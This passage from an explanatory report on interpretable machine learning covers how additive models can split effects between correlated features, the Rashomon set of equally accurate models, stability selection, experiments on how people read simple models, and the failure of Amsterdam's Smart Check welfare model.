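| C | +0.1 | −0.2 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

The three models make identical predictions for typical customers. Yet a reader of model A would say that age is irrelevant, a reader of B that older people are safer, and a reader of C that they are riskier. The models' predictions also differ greatly for unusual applicants. For someone who arrived from abroad and took a first loan at 40, the odds of default in model C are about 55 times those in model B. If the bank's records contain few such people, measuring accuracy will hardly help the bank choose between the models.

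More generally, if some curve hᵢ(xᵢ) is close to a sum of curves hⱼ(xⱼ) for the other features, the analyst can add any multiple of hᵢ to feature i's curve and subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from feature j's curve. The predictions barely change. Centring the curves does not prevent this, and more flexible curves make the problem worse because they can approximate one another in more ways.

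*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* demonstrates it with simulated data. The outcome is

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

and X₅ is itself X₃² plus a little noise, so a curve for X₃ can replace the curve for X₅. The researchers fitted neural additive models, which are GAMs with a small neural network for each curve:

| Features in the model | Test error | Spread over five runs |
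|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₅, X₆ (the true ones) | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |
| All features | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |

The true features predict slightly better than the substitutes, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible. Someone who did not know the formula would have little reason to prefer X₅ to X₃. The model with all features predicts best, although four of its features have no direct effect on the outcome.

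One proposed remedy penalises correlation between the fitted curves during training. If two features are identical, the penalised model arbitrarily keeps one and drops the other, as the lasso does.

### Single curves and pair terms

EBMs and similar models often include terms for pairs of features, which creates another exchange. A term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) can represent anything that f₁(x₁) can, so any part of a single curve can move into the pair term. Suppose a bank's model adds the following points of risk:

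| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0 | 1 |
| Renter | 1 | 4 |

The software could store this whole table as the pair term and leave the curve for housing flat. A reader who looked only at that curve would think that housing has no effect in the model, although renting adds 3 points for people with late payments and 1 point for people without.

Purification, a procedure that Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues published in 2020, settles the division by moving as much as possible from the pair term into the single curves, until every row and column of the pair term averages zero. If all four groups are equally common, renting adds 2 points on average, and so does a late payment. The pair term then contains only what these averages leave out, which is +0.5 for owners without late payments and renters with them, and −0.5 for the other two groups.

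The result depends on how common the groups are. If 90 percent of owners and of renters have no late payment, the average effect of renting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 points instead of 2, even though the model's predictions have not changed. Purification gives everyone the same convention for drawing the curves, which is useful when comparing models, but a bank with different customers would get a different housing curve from an identical model. Purification also doesn't address concurvity, in which effects are exchanged between features.

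### Different algorithms, different stories

These exchanges matter in practice because algorithms for fitting GAMs handle them differently. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine algorithms on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. It measured how well each model ranks positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Average scores were between 86.4 and 86.6 for standard EBMs, another tree-based method, smooth curves called splines, and a method that favours flat steps.

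Their curves could still contradict each other. On the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending. A sparse version of the EBM showed almost none and was marginally more accurate (74.5 against 74.3). The spline model also predicted steeply rising risk with the length of a defendant's stay, while the flat-step model (74.2) showed no effect of length of stay. Chang and colleagues note that splines are overconfident where data are scarce, which may explain part of the second disagreement.

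The models disagree about race because their algorithms divide effects among correlated features differently. A standard EBM fits the features in turn, so each one can account for some of the remaining error. The sparse version always updates the feature that reduces the error most, so it may never use a weak feature that is correlated with stronger ones. The sparse model's flat curve for race therefore does not show that its predictions are neutral. Other features may have absorbed the effect, and an auditor who looked only at the race curve would then miss it.

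Sparse models can also do worse for small groups, because they may drop features that improve predictions for only a few people and so add little to average accuracy. On a census dataset used to predict income, the sparse EBM's error was 5 percent higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". On the COMPAS records, its error was 0.5 percent higher overall and 6 percent higher for the 31 Asian defendants, but it did better than the standard EBM for the 11 Native American defendants. The census result is fairly good evidence that sparsity can harm small groups, but the COMPAS groups are too small to show much.

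Chang and colleagues also tested which algorithms recover true curves. They fitted a GAM to real data, replaced the real outcomes with its predictions, and checked whether other algorithms could reconstruct its curves. Each algorithm did best on data from a model of its own type. Splines smoothed over real jumps, and the tree-based methods added jumps to smooth curves.

This second error weakens one of the paper's examples. In intensive care records, EBMs showed small drops in the risk of death when systolic blood pressure passed 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. This is plausible, and splines would have hidden such drops. But in the simulations, the tree-based methods also produced a drop near 175 and a jump at 225 when the true curve was smooth. We would need evidence about what doctors do at those thresholds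 to know whether the explanation is right. A similar drop in the curve for blood oxygen has a firmer explanation, because it occurs exactly at 332, the average value filled in for healthier patients whose oxygen wasn't measured.

On the whole, the researchers recommend tree-based GAMs, but their worst-case test only partly supports EBMs in particular. In that test, the algorithm that reconstructs the curves best scores 100 and the worst scores 0. On average, EBMs scored 38, splines 35 and the flat-step method 54.

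### The set of good models

Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some family whose error L is close to the lowest error that any model in the family achieves:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε and the family of models, so the set is partly a matter of judgement.

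For a linear model with two features, we can work the set out exactly. Return to the two credit bureaus, and suppose that their debt figures, scaled to have variance 1, have a correlation of 0.95. Suppose also that the best weights for predicting a loan's losses are 0.5 and 0.5, with an average squared error of 1. Changing the weights by d₁ and d₂ raises the error by

d₁² + d₂² + 2 × 0.95 × d₁d₂

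If d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, the last term cancels most of the first two, so moving weight from one bureau to the other reduces accuracy only slightly. With a tolerance of 0.05, either weight can be anywhere between −0.22 and 1.22, but their sum must be between 0.77 and 1.23.

This example suggests that an explanation drawn from any single model is unreliable. A bank could truthfully publish an excellent model in which higher debt at the first bureau lowers the expected loss, although another excellent model has the opposite sign. The example also suggests that the good models taken together contain dependable information. In every good model, expected losses rise when both debt figures rise together, and the analyst can report that without choosing between the bureaus. For this reason, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019 measuring a feature's importance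 across all good models and reporting the range.

A large set also lets the analyst choose among models that predict about equally well. The bank can take the one that relies on the better-run bureau, or one in which an extra late payment never improves the score. Advocates of glass-box models go further and treat large Rashomon sets as a reason to expect that a simple, accurate model exists.

Which conclusion matters more depends on the model's purpose. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* suggests that one well-defined model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need predictable behaviour, but that relying on one is risky for someone who wants to understand the data. It recommends showing experts several good models in that case. Even for automated decisions, the choice of model can be hard to defend to the individuals it affects. The applicant who took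 a first loan at 40 would be rejected under one model and might be accepted under another, and the bank could not use accuracy to justify the difference.

Even when all the accurate models in a family agree, they may share the same mistake about the world. Most accurate models of the pneumonia records, for example, would probably treat asthma as protective.

### What stability methods repair

If a lasso's selections vary with the sample, an analyst can measure the variation and keep only the features it selects consistently. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed this in *Stability Selection* (2008). Their method fits the lasso to many random halves of the data and keeps a feature if it appears in at least, say, 80 percent of the fits. In their tests, the method made far fewer false selections than the ordinary lasso and found almost as many real features.

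The method also comes with a guarantee, which *Variable selection with error control* (2011) calls particularly attractive and extends to a variant that uses pairs of non-overlapping halves. If each fit selects about q of p features, and a feature must appear in a share π of the fits, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 300 features, ten selected each time and a threshold of 80 percent, this is 100/(0.6 × 300), or about 0.56. The original guarantee assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some are correlated with relevant ones.

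Near-duplicates can also make the method fail through vote splitting. Each of the two bureaus' debt figures would appear in about half of the fits, so neither would reach 80 percent, and the final model would contain no measure of debt. Faletto and Bien proved that stability selection can rank both proxies below a less important feature. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) notes that their proof needs only three features, so the problem is not limited to huge datasets.

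Faletto and Bien solve this by counting votes for clusters. If the analyst declares the two debt figures a cluster, every fit that uses either of them counts as a vote for the cluster, and the final model can use a weighted average of the two. This works well when the analyst knows the clusters or can estimate them reliably.

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) avoids the need for clusters by comparing sets of features by what they can predict instead of which features they contain. In a breast cancer dataset, the genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP have one of 0.994. A model that uses H3F3A and IL1RN shares no genes with one that uses EIF5B and IAPP, but the two can make almost the same predictions. If the two pairs were unrelated to each other, the paper's measure of similarity between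 these models would be 0.974² + 0.994² = 1.94, out of a maximum of 2.

Their method returns several stable models instead of one. On one simulated dataset, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a test error of 17.38, the cluster version kept eight and had an error of 9.20, and the new method kept twelve and had an error of 0.32. The new method's advantage was much smaller in a second simulation. The plain lasso made about 4.5 false selections there, by a measure that allows for correlation, and all three stability methods reduced this to about 1 without predicting any worse.

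Zhang and colleagues then predicted the activity of ESR1, a gene important in hormone-sensitive breast cancer, from measurements of 189 tumours. They found sets of three genes that predicted it almost equally well and differed only in whether they contained EIF4G1 or TOP1. A plain lasso would probably have selected one of these two genes and given the other a weight of zero. When both sets are reported, a biologist can see that the data cannot separate the two genes and that doing so would take an experiment.

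## Experiments on people who are shown simple models

A model can have stable, meaningful weights and still not help the person using it. Researchers have tested whether simple models help by showing different displays to similar groups of people and comparing what they do. Some experiments measure whether people can work out the model's output, which Lipton calls simulatability. Others measure whether people read a weight or a curve correctly, follow the model when it is right, or notice when it is wrong. Displays that helped people with one task often did not help with another.

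### Calculating by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the most basic ability, which is working out a model's output. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. For logistic regression, people followed a worksheet through the arithmetic and answered "yes" if the probability was at least 0.5. For a neural network, they filled in the same worksheet once for every unit. In the paper's example with two inputs, this takes 18 multiplications, compared with two for a logistic regression on the same inputs.

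People next had to say what the answer would be if one of the inputs changed. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for redoing them, so they had to judge what difference the change would make. The change reversed the answer in half of the cases, so repeating the previous answer was no better than guessing.

People did well enough on both questions with trees and logistic regressions for Slack and colleagues to call those models locally interpretable, but did well enough only on the first question with neural networks. People also took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. Isaac Lage and colleagues had earlier found a milder effect in six studies with 900 people, in which more complicated sets of rules slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate.

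This is good evidence that people without training can follow a small logistic regression when a worksheet guides them. The professionals in Dervovic and colleagues' study, who had no worksheet and had to estimate probabilities, mostly could not. The comparison with neural networks is less informative. The researchers used artificial data so simple that every model was perfectly accurate, so the network's extra calculations did not improve its accuracy. The network also needed more operations than the logistic regression, so its size may have caused the difficulty. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a small network may be easier to follow than a very large tree. Because the features were called a, b and c, the study could not test whether people understood what a model relied on.

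### Pricing apartments with a linear model

In the largest study of the question, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, used a linear regression to help estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

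The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight (those two and six others, such as the distance to the subway), and whether people saw its weights. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and both versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

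In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. The results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| Presentation | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Average error in estimating the price |
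|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the weights made the small model much easier to simulate. With eight features, people who saw all the weights guessed the model's predictions worse than people who saw none. Eight features is few for a real credit or hospital model, so even models smaller than those used in practice can be too hard for people to simulate.

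The second column of figures shows how closely people followed the model. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the small visible model more closely than the large hidden one, but found no significant difference. People would have made smaller errors if they had copied the model's predictions. Those with the small visible model did say they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

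The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. They expected people who saw the model's weights to be better at correcting it, although they had not committed to this prediction in advance.

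Seeing the weights instead made people worse at correcting the model's errors. For the invented apartment, people who saw the weights gave average estimates of $1.48 million (two features) and $1.38 million (eight features), closer to the model's inflated figure than the $1.36 million and $1.25 million given by people who did not see them. For the real apartment, seeing the weights also made estimates less accurate, and people without a model were the most accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, had almost the same results.

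### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

The third experiment did not reproduce the harm. Its 1,000 participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without a model. They then saw the model and revised their estimates. The researchers could therefore measure how far each person moved towards the model, using a standard quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

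Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one, in line with the first two experiments. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting the predictions for the two overpriced apartments.

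Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. The first is information overload. The weights and sums on the screen may take up so much attention that people overlook an odd apartment, whereas in the third experiment they had considered each apartment before seeing the model. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimates while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who could see the small model's weights correctly guessed that it would predict a high price, while those who could not see them wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout. This mistake may have helped the second group, because their low guesses pulled their own estimates towards a more sensible price.

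The fourth experiment tested this explanation on 800 people. It left out the guessing step, which removed that source of anchoring, and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants also saw a message that marked unusual apartments as possible outliers. Their average estimates for two overpriced apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, were:

| Presentation | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
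|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, the people who saw the weights did worse again, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. The difference was no longer significant when people were shown the message. This is good evidence that people had overlooked the odd layouts and that a simple warning can largely solve the problem.

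The result is weaker evidence that too much information was the cause. The visible model in this experiment had only two weights and a constant. In the first experiment, overload should have been worst for people who saw eight weights, yet those who saw two gave higher estimates for the invented apartment. Anchoring may explain that. People may also have treated the visible sum as a justification, since seeing three bathrooms at $350,000 each gave them a reason for the high price. The researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

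The study also contains some evidence in favour of visible weights. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its weights and seen that it overvalued bathrooms. Statisticians looking for a fault could therefore find it in the same display that hid it from participants pricing one apartment after another. A bank's auditor is in the statisticians' position, and its loan officers are usually in the participants'.

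### Data scientists and doctors reading curves

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied professional data scientists rather than crowd workers. The participants were given a model that used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless software might do when ages are missing. This produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions.

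Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model. Six of them used a GAM and its shape functions. The other five used SHAP, a post-hoc tool that explains predictions with Shapley values, on a black box made of many decision trees. Four of the eleven expressed doubt about the spike at 38. One GAM user said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. On average, the participants found 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

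The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Those with the GAM answered more questions about the displays correctly than those with SHAP, and found the work less demanding. For about half of each group, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more sceptical than SHAP users. But it did not significantly change how ready for use they thought the model was. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

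Few participants knew what the displays showed. When asked what the score on the axis of a feature's plot meant, 1.9 percent described it accurately and 47.6 percent showed no understanding. Many mistook the score for the model's prediction. These figures combine the two tools, so they don't show how well the GAM users did separately.

This is fair evidence that people find a GAM easier to read than SHAP plots of a black box. The two models were different but about equally accurate. Several of the researchers had helped develop the GAM software, which makes the unflattering results more convincing. In the user study in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), machine learning practitioners also made better use of additive explanations than of non-additive ones, even though the non-additive ones tended to describe the black box more accurately.

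Researchers recommend GAMs most often for use by doctors. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review parts of a model that predicts death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined eight plots, four of single features and four of pairs of features. The research team judged that half of the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half did not.

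When the doctors read values off the plots, 91 percent of their answers were correct. They also judged whether statements were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 a minute carried less risk than a rate of 30, and got 83 percent right, where guessing would get 50 percent. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about two thirds of these answers. They typically rated their own understanding as "certain". These results support decomposability, since people with no background in machine learning could mostly read each part of the model by itself.

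The doctors then decided which plots the hospital should keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed even about whether to reject the four plots that the research team considered medically wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards, as some doctors kept most plots and would treat the output with caution, while others kept only what matched their knowledge. In the pneumonia project, the case for readable models depended on doctors recognising the asthma weight as dangerous and agreeing to change it. With less obvious patterns, the final model may depend on which doctor edits it. However, the study was small and the doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would probably have them discuss each plot.

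Making the model short enough to review also made it worse at ranking patients by risk. With all 714 available features, a GAM ranked them as well as the best neural network did (0.872 against 0.870, where 1 is perfect). But a reviewer would have had to consider 714 single curves and up to about 254,500 pair terms. The researchers cut the model to 34 features, with 34 single curves and 34 pair terms, and its score fell to 0.850, about the same as a logistic regression with all 714 features (0.848).

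Language models might take over some of this reading. In 2023 Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues showed, using healthcare examples, how a language model can go through a GAM curve by curve, summarise it and point out shapes that contradict medical knowledge. These examples don't establish whether doctors make better decisions with such summaries, and the data scientists' trust in their plots is a reason to test that before relying on the summaries.

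### Counting the kinks

The doctors complained about curves that fluctuated with small changes in a feature. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much such fluctuations matter. They took 144 plots from three kinds of GAM fitted to 20 real datasets, and removed the labels so that only the shape could affect people's ratings. Fifty-seven people who had passed a test of reading line graphs rated the mental effort that the plots required on a scale from 1 to 9.

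The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning places where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse. The fitted formula is

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

so each additional kink adds less than the one before. In one example, three GAMs drew the curve for the same feature with 4, 6 and 50 kinks. The formula predicts ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1, which means that choosing a different algorithm can turn an easy plot into a hard one.

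The formula explains 86.4 percent of the variation in the plots' average ratings, each taken over at least twelve people. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the formula would predict one person's rating less well. When people chose the harder of two plots, the formula's prediction matched their choice 75 percent of the time, contradicted it 16 percent of the time and was a tie otherwise.

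The study measured how hard people thought the plots were, but a plot that seems easy may still mislead them. Kruschel and colleagues do report a preliminary finding that more people misread values on the plots with higher predicted effort. They suggest that developers could use the formula to choose simpler curves during training. But smoothing may remove something real, such as the drop in the blood oxygen curve that came from filled-in measurements. Developers might also remove the planted spike at age 38 because it would look like an unnecessary kink.

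### Inferring what an explanation does not contain

People can read a display correctly and then draw conclusions that it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half received explanations of a logistic regression with seven features, and the rest received explanations of a decision tree with three. The models predicted whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease.

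Each person saw four explanations in random order. One was the model itself, shown as an equation with a table of weights or as a drawing of the tree. Another was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. A third was a map of how the prediction for one patient would change with two of the features. The last was a sentence describing the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. All four were exactly true of the model, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

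For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the bar chart shows which feature is most important, but not whether more of that feature raises or lowers the risk, because its bars show only the size of a feature's importance.

People correctly judged 85 percent of the statements that could be decided from the map, 68 percent of those that could be decided from the bar chart, 53 percent for the sentence and 50 percent for the model itself. So showing people all of a small, supposedly transparent model produced the least understanding, at least among those without technical training.

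Participants did much worse on statements that an explanation neither confirmed nor ruled out. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. The best result was 39 percent correct, with the sentence describing a change. The map and the bar chart, which people understood best, were among the most likely to mislead them. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

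The size of this effect may depend on the questionnaire format, because people tend to assume that questions have answers and so may choose "impossible to infer" less often than they should. Another result casts doubt on the measure. People who scored higher on a test of reading graphs did slightly worse on the statements that could be judged from the explanations, which is hard to explain if those statements measured reading skill. Still, the main error resembles one that experts make with linear models. A neuroscientist who assumes that a large weight shows where a brain signal is located also draws a conclusion that the number, though correct, does not support.

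A readable model may even make such errors more likely. Xuan and colleagues found that people were worse at recognising the limits of explanations for the decision tree than for the logistic regression, although the tree used fewer features. They compare this with a 2022 study of public policy problems, in which Andrew Bell and colleagues measured whether people could anticipate the output of a linear regression, a decision tree and a black box, or name each model's most important feature. People found the black box as explainable as the two interpretable models, possibly because those models gave them more information than they could absorb. Many also assumed that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important, which is not always true.

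### Learning from a simple model

In most of these studies, the model makes a prediction and a person tries to understand it. People can also use a simple model to learn to do a task themselves. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), by Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan, used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half fake. People are not naturally good at telling such reviews apart, so the researchers wrote tutorials about the patterns that two models had found, and also highlighted the words that the models relied on.

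One model was a linear SVM with a weight for each word, which classified 86.3 percent of the reviews correctly. The other was BERT, a neural language model from 2018, which classified 90.9 percent correctly. Lai, Liu and Tan concluded that tutorials and explanations from the linear SVM were more useful to people than those from BERT. This benefit is different from simulatability, because nobody had to predict what the SVM would do. It matters most when a person makes the final decision. If the model decided alone, BERT would be the better choice because it is more accurate.

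BERT's disadvantage may lie partly in the tools for explaining it. The SVM's highlights came directly from its weights, so they showed exactly how each word counted. One version of BERT's highlights came from its attention values, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each word but not whether the word counts as a sign of a fake. Another came from LIME, which only approximates BERT's behaviour. Language models have also improved greatly since 2020 and can describe patterns in plain sentences, which may teach people more than highlighted words do.

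### From short tasks to real decisions

The experiments only partly support the claim that people can understand simple models. Showing people the inside of a small model helps them work out or read what it does with particular inputs, but does not reliably help them judge when the model deserves trust. The best-controlled study found that seeing the inside can make that judgement harder.

People are also poor judges of how well they understand a model, so a survey in which users call a model transparent is weak evidence that they understand it. The data scientists were confident even though they missed most of the planted faults, and the people who read too much into a bar chart were more confident than those who did not.

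It is unclear how far these results apply to banks and hospitals. Most participants were crowd workers who received a flat payment and lost nothing by being wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid up to $2.50 for a session, and the average person finished Xuan and colleagues' questionnaire in about 13 minutes. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard for years may learn where it fails or may stop checking it, and short experiments cannot show which. The studies of professionals were more realistic but much smaller, except for Kaur and colleagues' survey, whose participants could not explore the data themselves.

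The studies also measured different things, including yes-or-no answers, errors in dollars and ratings of effort, so their results cannot be combined into a single ranking of models. Because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions the same to isolate the effect of the display, their results cannot show whether a more accurate black box would lead to better decisions than a slightly less accurate visible model. The hotel-review study involved that trade-off, but only on one task and with an older language model.

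An institution can avoid some of these limits by testing its own staff. A bank could mix a few applications that it knows its model misjudges into the normal workload, and compare how many of these errors officers catch with and without the weights on the screen. The apartment experiments suggest adding two conditions, one in which a warning marks unusual applicants and another in which officers record their own judgement before they see the model's prediction.

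## Simple models in public use and how they failed

Four public cases give some evidence of what happens when an institution relies on a simple model and its mistakes harm people, which short experiments cannot show. The cases are a welfare model in Amsterdam, a formula for kidney function, a sepsis alarm in American hospitals, and a score that France's family-benefits agency uses to choose whom to check. All four models are simple in form, although the evidence for this is second-hand in the French case. They differ in who could see the model, what went wrong, and whether reading the model helped anyone find or fix the fault. The cases became well known because the models went wrong, so they can show how readable models fail but not how often.

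### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Officials hoped for fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

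Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose this type of model over more opaque ones because people could follow it. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the algorithm "makes transparent and explainable which data led to the label".

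The city was also unusually open. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested documents and code in January 2023, the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests on the records itself and gave them the totals.

By then the city knew that its first model was biased. In 2022 the team had applied it to about eleven months of recent applications and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

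These comparisons depend on what one counts as bias. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

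The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Dutch applicants fared worse on the third measure. The second and fourth rows together imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 60 percent of the others, were labeled "investigation-worthy". When these rates differ, any model that wrongly flags someone must treat the groups unequally on either the second measure or the fourth.

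To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. Non-Western applicants whom staff had labelled investigation-worthy counted for less, and those whom staff had cleared counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western applicants. For example, if 60 of 100 past non-Western cases had the label, counting each of them as 0.8 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.3 would lower the labelled share from 60 to 48 percent. After the team retrained the model, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

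The city then piloted the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased and were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

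Chance may explain some of the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 women and 98 of 800 men, women would have been 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Chance would be a less plausible explanation for the same percentage gap if there were more false flags. Even if chance played a part, the equal treatment the city had measured before the pilot did not carry over to new applicants.

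### Why the curves could not reveal the bias

An EBM with a yes-or-no target adds up its curves on the log-odds scale. If Smart Check's score was the probability that such a model normally gives, 0.56 corresponds to log-odds of 0.24. Ignoring any terms for pairs of features, the model flagged an applicant when

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅) > 0.24

Anyone with the model could inspect all 15 curves and work out why it flagged a given person, but they would have needed facts from outside the curves to tell whether it flagged the right people.

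The labels are one such fact. The curves describe which applications past staff considered worth investigating, and the city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. Suppose staff had checked foreigners' papers more strictly and therefore found more errors in them. If foreigners also tend to have more addresses on file, the curve for addresses would rise, just as it would if people with many addresses really did make more mistakes.

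The curves also don't show who has which features. Suppose a curve adds 0.4 to the log-odds of anyone with four or more addresses, and that 10 percent of honest Dutch applicants and 25 percent of honest foreign applicants have that many. The curve then raises the scores of two and a half times as large a share of honest foreign applicants, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. To find this out, the city needed data on nationality, which it had deliberately kept out of the model. Adding a curve for nationality would not have reliably revealed the disparity either, because correlated features can absorb such an effect, as Chang and colleagues' COMPAS models showed for race.

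The threshold and the population matter just as much. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. Suppose a model flags half of the applicants who deserve investigation and 30 percent of those who do not. Among 1,000 applicants, the results would be:

| Applicants who deserve investigation | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
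|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 150 | 38% |
| 70 | 35 | 279 | 89% |

The model and the threshold are the same in both rows. For this reason, Lighthouse Reports thinks that the pilot's threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved the problem of too many flags. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

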